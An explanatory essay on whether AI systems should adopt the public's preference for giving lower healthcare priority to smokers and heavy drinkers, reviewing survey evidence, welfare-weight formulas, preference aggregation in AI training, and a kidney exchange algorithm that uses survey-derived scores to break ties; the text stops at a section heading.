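# Should AI systems inherit the public's preference for giving lower priority to people responsible for their illness?

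## What these preferences are and how an AI system could take them on

When there is not enough of a treatment for everyone who would benefit, health systems have to ration it, which means deciding who gets it. Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it. Both are 30 and have no other major health problems. Before diagnosis, one had a single alcoholic drink a month and the other had five a day. Who should get the kidney?

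In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave 289 people online this choice and others like it. They specified drinking before diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list, so the question concerns past conduct only. Heavy drinking can contribute to kidney disease, and most people in experiments of this kind choose the lighter drinker. Someone who does so because the heavy drinker helped to cause their own illness has a *responsibility-sensitive preference*, meaning they prefer that people whose conduct contributed to their own need get less or wait longer. The answer is also a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they would choose in a survey or experiment and may differ from what they would do on a real transplant committee.

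Such answers matter for AI because of a common view that AI systems should take their values from people's combined preferences. Any system that makes or advises on decisions has an *AI value target*, the set of values or the objective that its developers built or trained it to follow. One way to choose the target is to ask many people what they want and then combine their preferences into one ranking, score or objective, a step called *aggregation*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists aggregation among the assumptions behind the dominant practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. The assumption is that a system serves many people well when it satisfies their combined preferences as far as it can. The paper rejects this assumption, partly because the sum of what people say they prefer may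 not match what is morally acceptable. That objection applies directly to the two patients.

### Responsibility, prognosis and worth

A person could give the kidney to the lighter drinker for quite different reasons, and you can't tell which from their answer alone. They may think the heavy drinker brought the illness on and so has a weaker claim. They may think the kidney would do less good because the heavy drinker has a poorer prognosis, perhaps from damage to other organs or a risk of relapse. Or they may think less of heavy drinkers as people.

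Only the thought about causing the illness concerns responsibility. Prognosis concerns how much a patient would gain from treatment, and it counts just as much against someone whose poor outlook is bad luck. Worth can count against a patient for things unrelated to the illness. For example, some of the scenarios in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which were taken from earlier research, describe patients by the number of serious crimes they have committed. Crime does not cause kidney failure, so a respondent who ranks a patient lower for it is judging the patient's worth.

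A smoker might be given lower priority because smoking contributed to the illness or because it worsens the prognosis, and the two reasons don't always apply together. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) includes one scenario about lung cancer, to which smoking contributes, and another about hip replacement. In the hip scenario, smoking did not cause the patient's osteoarthritis, but it makes recovery from surgery harder. A surgeon could put that smoker later on the list without holding the patient responsible for anything.

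An experimenter who wants to isolate responsibility therefore has to rule out the other explanations. Hosseini and his co-authors, adapting an earlier study of human respondents, equalised the medical effects of the behaviour between the two patients, so that prognosis could not explain a preference for one of them. Judgments of the patients' worth still could, and varying what the patient knew helps to separate these from responsibility. In one version the patient knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure; in another the patient did not know but could easily have found out; in a third the patient neither knew nor had easy access to the information. Patients who could not have known the risk should be judged less responsible, while plain dislike of drinkers may stay the same. The short description of two patients at the start of this section has neither safeguard, so choosing the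 lighter drinker does not show the reason for the choice.

People may also judge someone responsible without wanting them to lose out. Hosseini and colleagues ask separately whether the patient is responsible for the behaviour, for the illness, and for being without the treatment, and a person can say yes only to the first. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2024), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Welfare Weights for Health*, list reasons why somebody might regard smoking as largely a personal choice and still want public money to pay for smokers' treatment. One reason is compassion for basic needs, and another is the view that people who take risks owe only the expected cost of those risks, which a cigarette tax could collect in advance.

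### Putting a number on priority

To act on a preference like this, a computer program needs it in numerical form. Economists often use a *social welfare function*, a formula that scores outcomes for a whole group from how each member fares. Robson and his co-authors use this one:

W = Σ wᵢ U(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the health of person i, measured in years of life adjusted for illness and disability. U converts health into social value. The *welfare weight* wᵢ sets how much a gain to person i counts compared with the same gain to someone else. The weights each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The program calculates W for every possible allocation and picks the one with the highest W.

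In an invented example, each of the two kidney patients has 2 healthy years left without a transplant. With one, the lighter drinker would have 10 and the heavy drinker, for whom the organ is a better match, would have 12. For simplicity, U(h) is the number of healthy years.

| Weights (lighter drinker, heavy drinker) | W if the lighter drinker gets the kidney | W if the heavy drinker gets the kidney | Who gets it |
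|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.0 | Heavy drinker |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.0 | Lighter drinker |

The patients' health is identical in both rows. Moving a tenth of the weight from one patient to the other changes who gets the kidney and reduces the group's total years of healthy life from 14 to 12. The lighter drinker gets the kidney once their weight passes 10/18, or about 0.56. If both patients stood to gain the same number of years, any difference in weight would decide who gets it, even 0.501 against 0.499.

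Real estimates are larger than that. Robson and colleagues used the choices of 569 people in the United Kingdom to estimate that a small health gain to a non-smoker has about 60% more social value than the same gain to a smoker. If that ratio held for larger gains, a smoker would have to gain more than 12.8 years to get the treatment ahead of a non-smoker who would gain 8.

The 60% is a net figure. People in the experiment also disliked inequality in health as such, and smokers are on average the less healthy group, so this dislike pulled in the smokers' favour. The formula for the value of a gain to person i relative to person j is

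(wᵢ / wⱼ) × (hⱼ / hᵢ)^ε

where ε measures aversion to inequality; their estimate of it is about 1.45. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a non-smoker can expect 70 healthy years and a smoker 60. The second factor is then (60/70)^1.45, or about 0.8, and a direct weight of 2 to 1 in favour of the non-smoker shrinks to 1.6 to 1.

The formula already accounts for prognosis in h, the health a patient would have after treatment. If survey respondents gave the heavy drinker lower priority because they expected the transplant to go badly, and a designer turns their answers into a lower w, the formula counts the poor prognosis twice. The designer can't detect this from the weight alone, because a weight of 0.4 could come from a view about responsibility, prognosis or worth.

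### Three routes into an AI system

The most direct route, just described, is to ask people to choose between patients, fit numbers to their answers, and put those numbers into the objective that a program maximises. Freedman and her colleagues did this in simulation, using the numbers only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, collected answers that could be used similarly. Robson's team has published code that anyone can use to compute weights for a population from data on its health, sex, income and smoking. Weights like these are at least visible, so an official or a patients' group can look up the number for smokers and object to it.

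Training a model on human choices is less transparent. The standard method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer pools the comparisons and trains the model towards the kind of answer people picked. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method largely sidesteps the social choice problem of how to reconcile people who disagree. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose to give a kidney to the lighter drinker of two patients. In the usual statistical model, the chance that a person picks one option over another depends on the gap between their scores, and a 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A system that always takes the higher-scoring option will then give the kidney to the lighter drinker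 in every such case, so the 30 people who disagreed have no effect on who gets treated.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also write the combined preference as a weighted sum, but their weights apply to the people whose preferences are combined, whereas the weights in W apply to the patients. Weighting respondents equally can therefore produce unequal weights for patients, as it does when most respondents give heavy drinkers lower priority.

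Dickerson and his co-authors provide the clearest example of a language model acquiring the preference through training. They used the decisions of 132 people, who each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They used thirty decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, for *fine-tuning*, which is extra training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples. They tested the models on the other ten. Before fine-tuning, the four open models chose the lighter drinker significantly less often than people did, but afterwards they did so about as often. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of the test decisions before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards.

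Nobody had written a rule about alcohol, and the examples contained only descriptions of patients and the choices people made, so the models could not learn the reasons for those choices. Ordinary chatbot training has a similar but weaker effect, because the people who compare answers are seldom asked who should get a kidney, and any views they have about responsibility reach the model indirectly.

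The last way an AI system could take on these preferences is through written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and states that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". If the public helped to write such a document, it could come to include a principle about personal responsibility.

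Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The participants fell into two opinion groups. Anthropic kept the statements that had enough support in both, reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers, and trained a small model on the result. One related proposal was that the AI should "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". It failed because the two groups disagreed about it, as did a proposal to put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner, had already removed some statements, including a proposal to restrict AI use by people with a criminal record. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with such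 decisions.

Public input can shape an AI system's principles while developers keep the final decision. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions, and researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of more than a dozen outside reviewers of Claude's constitution, observes that Anthropic does not present it as a constitution "flowing from the governed".

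### The dispute

On any of these routes, somebody has to decide whether to include the preference against heavy drinkers. One reason to doubt that it should be included is that it is mostly about other people. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as BLTC Research's *Preference* recounts, distinguished in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and *external preferences*, which are about what others do or get. This preference can be partly personal, since a teetotaller who expects to need a kidney one day has something to gain from a rule against drinkers. But most people who answer these surveys are deciding who should get a treatment that they will never need themselves.

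A developer who thinks that some preferences should not count can remove or correct them before aggregation. This is called *filtering*, or preference laundering. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses external and antisocial preferences under the heading of laundering. There are four main positions on whether to filter the preference for giving lower priority to people responsible for their illness. Some people would keep it because it is the public's. Others would keep it because they think it just, often because they accept *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities due to luck are unjust while those due to responsible choice may be just. Opponents would filter it out, however large the majority that holds it. A fourth group would let the public decide, by asking people which of their own preferences an AI system should act on.

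## How many people would give smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority

In published surveys, between about 8% and 80% of people would favour patients with healthier habits. The share varies by country, but it seems to depend more on the question, since the same respondents can reject using lifestyle to set priorities in general and then give heavy drinkers lower priority a few questions later.

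### Sharing health among smokers and non-smokers

The estimate that a health gain counts about 60% more for a non-smoker than for a smoker comes from an online experiment that Robson and colleagues ran between December 2021 and April 2022. In each round, participants divided a budget among three hypothetical people. Each person had a multiplier that converted units of the budget into years of healthy life, so the same spending could give one person more health than another. Participants moved sliders and watched each person's health change until they had spent the whole budget.

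For the first ten rounds, participants knew only the multipliers, and their choices showed how much total health they would give up to make the three people's health more equal. In later rounds, the researchers added a label for sex, income or smoking. In the smoking rounds, one person was always a non-smoker, and the other two smoked about 5, 10 or 30 cigarettes a day. The multipliers varied independently of the labels, so a participant who kept giving the non-smoker more health was reacting to the smoking rather than the stated effect of the treatment.

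Of the 569 UK participants, 244 did the smoking rounds. Of these, 70.1% gave the non-smoker a significantly larger share of health and 27.5% showed no significant preference, which leaves about 2% who favoured smokers. By contrast, 79.5% of the same people gave men and women equal shares. The other 325 participants saw incomes instead of smoking status, and only 30.2% favoured the poorest person.

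For two equal-sized groups, the fitted model gives non-smokers a direct weight almost twice that of smokers. The researchers put healthy life expectancy at 69.6 years for non-smokers and 60.2 for smokers, so aversion to health inequality brings the ratio down to the 60% figure:

1.99 × (60.2 / 69.6)^1.45 ≈ 1.99 × 0.81 ≈ 1.6

Participants also rated how far people are responsible for their smoking, from 0 ("Not Responsible at All") to 10 ("Entirely Responsible"). The median rating was 10 and the mean was almost 9. People who gave higher ratings favoured non-smokers more, and the researchers built this into a second version of the model. A parameter β sets the direct priority, with values above 1 favouring non-smokers:

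β = 0.773 × 1.924^θ

Here θ is the rating divided by 10. The table applies the estimates to two equal-sized groups. It shows the weight of a gain to a non-smoker when the same gain to a smoker has a weight of 1.

| Rating of smokers' responsibility | Direct weight only | After aversion to health inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 2.03 | 1.64 |
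| 10 | 2.36 | 1.91 |

On this model, somebody who rates smokers' responsibility at 4 would still give smokers more weight overall because their health is worse. The estimates at the top of the table are uncertain, because very few participants gave ratings near 0 and the data there are also compatible with equal weights. The table describes how people with different beliefs chose, but the researchers did not try to change anyone's beliefs, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed their mind.

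The 60% figure comes from the July 2024 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2025, Robson and colleagues report that the same 569 people showed "strong prioritisation" of non-smokers' health, but they give no percentage. The direction of the result is the same in both versions.

### Choosing one patient over another

Most surveys use a simpler task, *patient-level elicitation*, in which people choose which of two described patients should be treated. Support for penalising unhealthy lifestyles tends to be high in these surveys. *How do American and British Nonsmokers Value Secondhand Smoke Health Risks?* describes an earlier British survey by Shickle in which 74% of respondents chose a non-smoker over a smoker and 80% chose a light drinker over a heavy one.

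The largest survey of this kind gives a lower figure. In 2011 the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which puts the same questions to people in many countries, asked whether a heavy smoker or an equally sick non-smoker should have heart surgery first, or whether smoking should make no difference. *Who Shall Not Be Treated* (Rogge and Kittel, 2016) analysed the answers of 36,199 people in 28 countries. Of these, 42% put the non-smoker first and 58% said smoking should make no difference. The analysis left out the few people who put the smoker first, so the true share for the non-smoker is slightly below 42%.

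The option to treat the patients equally could account for much of the gap. Suppose that 42 people in 100 want the non-smoker first, 3 want the smoker first, and 55 think that smoking should not count. If everyone has to choose one patient and the 55 split evenly, the non-smoker gets 69.5 votes. A researcher would report that about 70% favour the non-smoker, although most respondents object to using smoking at all. A program fitted to these forced choices would learn from the 70%, and its data would contain no record of the objection.

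Support for treating the non-smoker first on the heart surgery question also varied widely by country, from just under 19% in Russia to 78% in the Philippines. Only six countries had a majority in favor: the Philippines, South Africa, the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. British, American and Dutch samples are common in this field, and a reader who knew only the results from those three countries would overestimate support elsewhere.

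### Lifestyle as a general rule

People are much less willing to endorse priority by lifestyle as a standing rule. *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions* (Diederich, Swait and Wirsik, 2012) asked a representative sample of 2,031 German adults, in face-to-face interviews in 2009, whether it was justifiable to treat certain groups "in preference to all others". Only 8.4% agreed for people with a healthy lifestyle, compared with 93.7% for people with a life-threatening disease and 72.5% for children. This wording probably understates support for using lifestyle to break a tie, because agreeing meant putting people with a healthy lifestyle ahead of people who were dying.

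The same Germans were far more willing to make patients pay. In another part of the questionnaire, 67.8% wanted smokers to pay part of the cost of their treatment and 70.9% wanted heavy drinkers to do so. Diederich and colleagues suggest that people reacted more strongly to concrete examples of behaviour than to an abstract "healthy lifestyle". They also point out that everyone still gets treated when patients pay part of the cost. On that reading, many Germans think smokers should bear some of the cost of smoking but don't want them to wait longer for a doctor.

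Borges and Pinho (2017), in *Should Lifestyles Be a Criterion for Healthcare Rationing?*, found a similar split in a Portuguese survey that collected 296 responses through social networks in 2015. Asked whether people with unhealthy lifestyles should have lower priority in treatment, 28.7% agreed and 51.4% disagreed. But when asked whether particular behaviours should lead to a loss of priority "if rationing healthcare is necessary", 51.0% said yes for smoking and 61.5% for heavy drinking. So at least a fifth of the sample would penalise smokers without having agreed to the general rule. These respondents may have accepted the second question's condition that somebody has to lose out. The sample is a poor guide to Portugal as a whole, since about 86% of respondents had been through higher education, compared with 17% of the population. This does not explain the gap between the two answers,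 however, because the same people gave both.

Borges and Pinho report that two earlier Portuguese surveys, one of students and health professionals, did not find support for giving lower priority to people responsible for their illness. Two papers on Bulgaria also found majorities against it. In *Holding individuals accountable for engaging in harmful health behaviours* (Pinho and Borges, 2019), most of the 322 respondents did not think that responsibility for illness should count. In *Are individual risky behaviours relevant to healthcare allocation decisions?* (Pinho, Durão and Zahariev, 2022), respondents faced dilemmas in which patients with different risky behaviours competed for treatment, and most preferred to draw lots. Both papers have 322 respondents, so they may have surveyed the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

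Surveys differ widely on how many people think lifestyle may play any part in setting priorities. In those cited by Rogge and Kittel, 66% of Finns and 49% of Germans accepted this in representative surveys, as did 90% of a group of German students, but only 25% of participants in a Swedish survey did. The students' survey was interactive, so it differed from the national German one in method as well as in participants.

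Some surveys ask about access to care rather than priority. The 2021 round of the ISSP asked whether people who harm their own health by how they live should still be able to use publicly funded care. ISSP's *Q6b Access to publicly funded health care* (2024) lists 30 countries for the question. NatCen's *The NHS in Scotland and England* (2023) reports answers from separate samples in Scotland and England. The American figures below are unweighted percentages calculated from the counts for the General Social Survey's *hlthdmg* question, excluding people who could not choose.

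| Place and year | Respondents | Should have access (%) | Neither (%) | Should not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2021 | 986 | 34 | 25 | 40 |
| Scotland, 2021 | 1,144 | 38 | 26 | 33 |
| United States, 2022 | 1,098 | 47 | 24 | 29 |

The order is surprising because England has a tax-funded service for everyone and the United States does not. Perhaps people who pay for each other's care through taxes are quicker to object to other people's habits, or perhaps Americans who accept publicly funded care at all tend to be generous about it. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. We also don't know what the 40% in England want. Some may want the health service to turn smokers away, while others may want to charge them, as most of the Germans did.

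### Lifestyle against need, age and benefit

A preference that decides a choice between near-identical patients may have little effect when the patients also differ in other ways, as real patients do. Researchers study this with discrete choice experiments, in which respondents choose between patients who differ in several features at once. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each feature affects the choices.

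In the German survey, interviewers showed respondents sets of three patients and asked whom to treat first and whom last. Severity of illness accounted for 50.0% of the influence on these rankings, quality of life for 24.7%, age for 12.0% and an unhealthy lifestyle for 0.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With everything else equal, the model predicted that respondents would be as likely to favor a patient with an unhealthy lifestyle as one without.

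Dutch respondents reacted quite differently. Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues (2020), in *Value judgment of new medical treatments*, asked 1,253 members of the public and 1,389 patients which of two people should receive a new treatment. An unhealthy lifestyle had caused the sudden illness in some of the cases, and an accident or genes had caused it in the others. The cause accounted for about 22% of the total influence on the public's choices. An unhealthy lifestyle lowered a patient's score by 0.65, about as much as cutting the benefit of the treatment from 10 extra years of life to 2, which lowered it by 0.64. For two patients who were otherwise the same, the model implies that the one who was not to blame would be chosen with a probability of

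1 / (1 + e^−0.65) ≈ 0.66

This may be partly because the German researchers never told respondents that the lifestyle had caused the illness. They listed "unhealthy life style: yes" next to the patient's age and occupation, and the phrase covered anything from smoking to too much sunbathing. Respondents had little reason to hold such a patient responsible for, say, a severe but unspecified disease. The German patients also differed sharply in how ill they were, so respondents may have ignored everything except severity. Nicolet and colleagues, by contrast, showed the cause of illness as an icon beside a graph, which they acknowledge may have drawn extra attention to it.

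*Varying Opinions on Who Deserves Collectively Financed Health Care Services*, another Dutch experiment, supports the point about severity. When a representative sample judged who deserves collectively financed care, medical need mattered most. Lifestyle also affected the judgments, especially when the need was less severe. An allocation rule that subtracted the same number of points from every smoker would not reflect that difference.

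Concern for people with poorer health prospects can even outweigh blame. In *Public preferences for responsibility versus public preferences for reducing inequalities*, Edlin, Tsuchiya and Dolan (2011) interviewed over 500 people in their homes in the United Kingdom about groups that differed both in responsibility for their illness and in lifetime health. Respondents cared about responsibility, but they appeared to give the "blameworthy" group higher priority than the other group when it had suffered a moderate loss of quality of life through its own behaviour and also had poorer health prospects.

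This fits the later British estimates better than it may seem to. With a direct weight of 1.99 and ε at 1.45, the two effects cancel out when smokers' health is about 62% of non-smokers' health. Compared with a non-smoker who can expect 69.6 healthy years, a smoker who can expect fewer than about 43 would therefore get more weight. The average smoker can expect 60.2, well above that threshold. A designer who used only the direct weight from such a study would leave out the part of the public's view that gives more weight to the sickest smokers.

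Two systematic reviews, by Whitty et al. (2014) and Gu et al. (2015), cover many more studies. According to Robson et al., both document widespread support for giving lower priority to people responsible for their ill-health, but the designs of the underlying studies do not show how strong this support is relative to other aims, such as helping the worst off or producing the most health. Nicolet et al. report that Gu et al. also found that people favour the young over the old and the more severely ill over the less severely ill, and that in studies that included the size of the health gain, people always preferred larger gains. Many people could therefore support penalising responsibility but want it to play only a small role.

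People also seem to care whether someone other than the patient is responsible. *Exploring what lies behind public preferences for avoiding health losses* (Singh, Longworth and colleagues, 2013) asked 1,030 people to trade off numbers of patients with different kinds of harm. They gave high priority to preventing infections caught in hospital, where the health service is at fault rather than the patient.

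### Which behaviours people penalise

People treat at least one other group more harshly than smokers, the usual example. The next table shows the answers from Borges and Pinho alongside the German views on part-payment and Shickle's British figures. The questions differ, so only the order of the groups can be compared across columns.

| Behaviour | Portugal: should lose priority (%) | Germany: should pay part of the cost (%) | Britain: would treat the other patient first (%) |
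|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal drug use | 65.5 | 76.4 | – |
| Heavy drinking | 61.5 | 70.9 | 80 |
| Smoking | 51.0 | 67.8 | 74 |
| Unhealthy diet | 29.7 | – | 60 |

In all the available figures, more people would penalise drug use than drinking, drinking than smoking, and smoking than an unhealthy diet. The Bulgarian respondents were also more willing to penalise drug use and heavy drinking than smoking, and least willing to penalise overeating. They were relatively willing to penalise dangerous driving. Among the German respondents, 74.7% wanted people who do extreme sports to pay part of their treatment costs.

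Borges and Pinho suggest that people are more lenient about poor diet because healthy food is expensive, which makes a bad diet less of a free choice. That would be a judgment about responsibility. But addiction can also make smoking, heavy drinking and illegal drug use less of a free choice, and illegal drug use is at the top of the list. Some respondents may be reacting to the behaviour being illegal, or may dislike the people who do it. No single weight for "people responsible for their illness" could represent these answers. A system that learned a penalty from questions about heavy drinkers and applied it to people with poor diets would be much harsher than the public is.

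### Who penalises whom

On the heart surgery question, a predicted 47% of non-smokers would put the non-smoker first, compared with 25% of smokers, with other characteristics held at their averages. Few other characteristics made much difference. Men were 1.6 percentage points more likely than women to favour the non-smoker, and neither age nor education had a detectable effect.

A quarter of smokers would put the non-smoker first, against their own apparent interest, so support doesn't come only from non-smokers favouring themselves. Smokers made up 23% of the sample. If only non-smokers had answered, support would have risen from 42% to about 47%, still short of a majority.

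Other studies find even less self-interest. In the British sharing experiment, participants' own characteristics did not predict how they divided health between smokers and non-smokers. The Dutch patients penalised an unhealthy lifestyle about as much as the general public did, although many had conditions such as diabetes or heart disease, for which others might blame them. *How do American and British Nonsmokers Value Secondhand Smoke Health Risks?* also describes a survey by Miraldo and colleagues, in which half the respondents agreed that the National Health Service should cover the costs of behaviours such as smoking and heavy drinking. People with risky habits were more likely to agree, but they were tolerant of other people's risky habits as well as their own.

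The regression results in the Portuguese survey are unsafe to use because the tables contain negative odds ratios. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so it cannot be negative. The unsafe results include the apparent finding that richer respondents penalise every behaviour more. The survey's simple percentages do not depend on the regressions.

There is less evidence on doctors, but it suggests that some share the view held by part of the public. In a survey of Norwegian doctors published in 2011, Bringedal and Feiring found that doctors considered personal responsibility relevant to priorities when resources are scarce, though to varying degrees.

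### What is safe to conclude about prevalence

Most British respondents give smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority when they choose between two patients or share out health among a few, and most Dutch and American respondents probably do the same in similar tasks. Across the 28 countries of the ISSP survey, around two in five respondents would give smokers lower priority, which is a large minority but not a majority. There is no comparable international figure for heavy drinkers. Wherever researchers asked the same people about both groups, respondents treated heavy drinkers more harshly than smokers, so support for penalising heavy drinkers is probably higher. But most of that evidence comes from small samples or from questions about payment.

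A safer conclusion is that few people want lifestyle to override serious medical need. The German rankings, the British interviews and the Dutch work on deservingness all suggest this, and no survey here clearly suggests the opposite. Much of the support therefore seems to be for considering responsibility when patients are otherwise similar. Anyone building the public's view into an AI value target would need to collect answers about cases where need and blame conflict, because a survey about similar patients can't show where the public would stop penalising smokers.

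## How survey answers became weights in a kidney exchange algorithm

Survey answers affect patients only when someone builds them into a procedure for choosing between patients. Freedman and colleagues did this with a kidney exchange algorithm. They published every step, from the first survey question to the simulated transplants, so their work is the clearest example of a program that applies the public's view of heavy drinkers.

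### How a kidney exchange works

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. If my donor's kidney suits you and your donor's suits me, we can both have a transplant. Three or four pairs can also swap in a ring, with each donor giving to the next patient. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a ring at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

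Each pair can take part in only one ring, so choosing one ring often rules out others. There are too many possible combinations for people to search, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of swaps, called a *matching*. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and the algorithm looks for the matching with the highest total weight. A committee usually sets the weights. In the United States, they have depended on factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. Freedman and her co-authors describe this process as often opaque and ad hoc, and wanted to see whether ordinary people's moral judgments could supply the weights instead.

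### Asking which attributes should count

The researchers first asked which facts about a patient an allocation policy may use. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a short description of the kidney waiting list and named four attributes that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded any attribute that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

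Respondents said 80 times that age should count and 10 times that it should not. Aspects of health that people generally think a patient can control, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions for and 5 against. Health problems outside the patient's control and unrelated to kidney disease had 44 for and 9 against. Having dependants had only 18 for and 5 against, and a criminal record had 9 for and 4 against. The researchers kept the top three categories.

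The ratio of 53 to 5 in favour of using controllable behaviour counts only participants who mentioned it unprompted, so it is weaker evidence of support than it looks. At least 42 of the 100 participants put it on neither list, and nobody asked them about it. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about criminal records, which more people might have accepted if they had been asked directly. The survey instructions also gave age as an example, which probably increased the number of people who listed it.

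This first survey determined which attributes appeared in the patient descriptions. Participants generally did not think race was an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out and the algorithm could not learn to use it. Controllable behaviour easily qualified, but the researchers had to choose one behaviour to represent the whole category, and they chose drinking. Judging by the Portuguese survey, a study using diet instead might well have produced a smaller penalty.

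### Twenty-eight choices between eight patients

For the second survey, the researchers gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 choices. The average participant finished in seven minutes, or about 15 seconds per pair.

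The table shows how often each patient won the comparisons they appeared in, and the score the researchers later calculated from the same choices.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94.0 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8 | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63.2 | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56.1 | 0.070 |
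| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5 | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3 | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 23.6 | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4 | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than skin cancer did. Among patients of the same age, light drinkers with skin cancer were chosen more often than heavy drinkers without it. Age mattered even more than drinking. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily did slightly better than a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank.

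The descriptions left out how ill each patient was, how long they had waited and how much they would gain from a transplant, so respondents had little to weigh against drinking.

### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. Each patient i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that a randomly chosen respondent picks patient i over patient j is

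P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients, a, b and c. Of 100 people judging each pair, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can set a's score at 1. The first result alone would give b a score of 37/63, or about 0.59, and the second would give c a score of 28/72, or about 0.39. But those scores predict that 60 people would choose b over c, and only 58 did. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the model uses the closest fit, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predicts each result to within about one percentage point.

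The scores in the table come from applying the same procedure to the 8,092 real choices. For the two 30-year-olds with no other health problems, who differ only in their drinking, the model predicts that the light drinker wins with probability

1 / (1 + 0.103) ≈ 0.91

Having five drinks a day lowers a patient's score by a factor of 6 to 10 across the four pairs of patients who differ only in drinking. Skin cancer in remission lowers it by a factor of roughly 3 to 4, and being 70 rather than 30 by a factor of 9 to 14.

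(The paper also lists scores built up from the three attributes separately. As printed, they put the healthy heavy drinker above the light drinker with cancer, probably because that column is in a different order from the rest of the table. The simulations did not use them.)

A patient's score reflects how many people would choose that patient, not how strongly they prefer that patient, so it is not a welfare weight. If everyone only slightly preferred light drinkers, the light drinker would still win every comparison and the gap in scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that although the top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, saving the first is not necessarily four times as important.

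### Using the scores only to break ties

The researchers never asked survey participants whether it would be better to save two light drinkers or three heavy drinkers. They therefore thought it would be wrong to let the scores affect how many people get a transplant, and used them only to choose between matchings of the same size.

The program's first run ignores the scores and finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Its second run considers only matchings that include at least Q patients and picks the one with the highest total of recipients' scores.

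Suppose there are three pairs. One has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. The other two each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so only two of the three patients will get kidneys. If the two type B patients are 30 and otherwise healthy, but one drank lightly and the other heavily, the program compares a total of s + 1.000 with a total of s + 0.103, where s is the score of the type A patient, and gives the kidney to the light drinker. But if the only options are a ring of three pairs and a swap between two, the program always chooses the ring, even if every patient in it is a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer.

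Ethicists have discussed a similar restriction for livers. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* (Hu and Primc, 2023) examines the proposal that responsibility should be used only to break ties between patients. Others had suggested this as a compromise in the long dispute over transplants for people with alcohol-related liver disease. How mild the rule is depends on how often ties occur and which patients are in them.

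### Who gained and who lost

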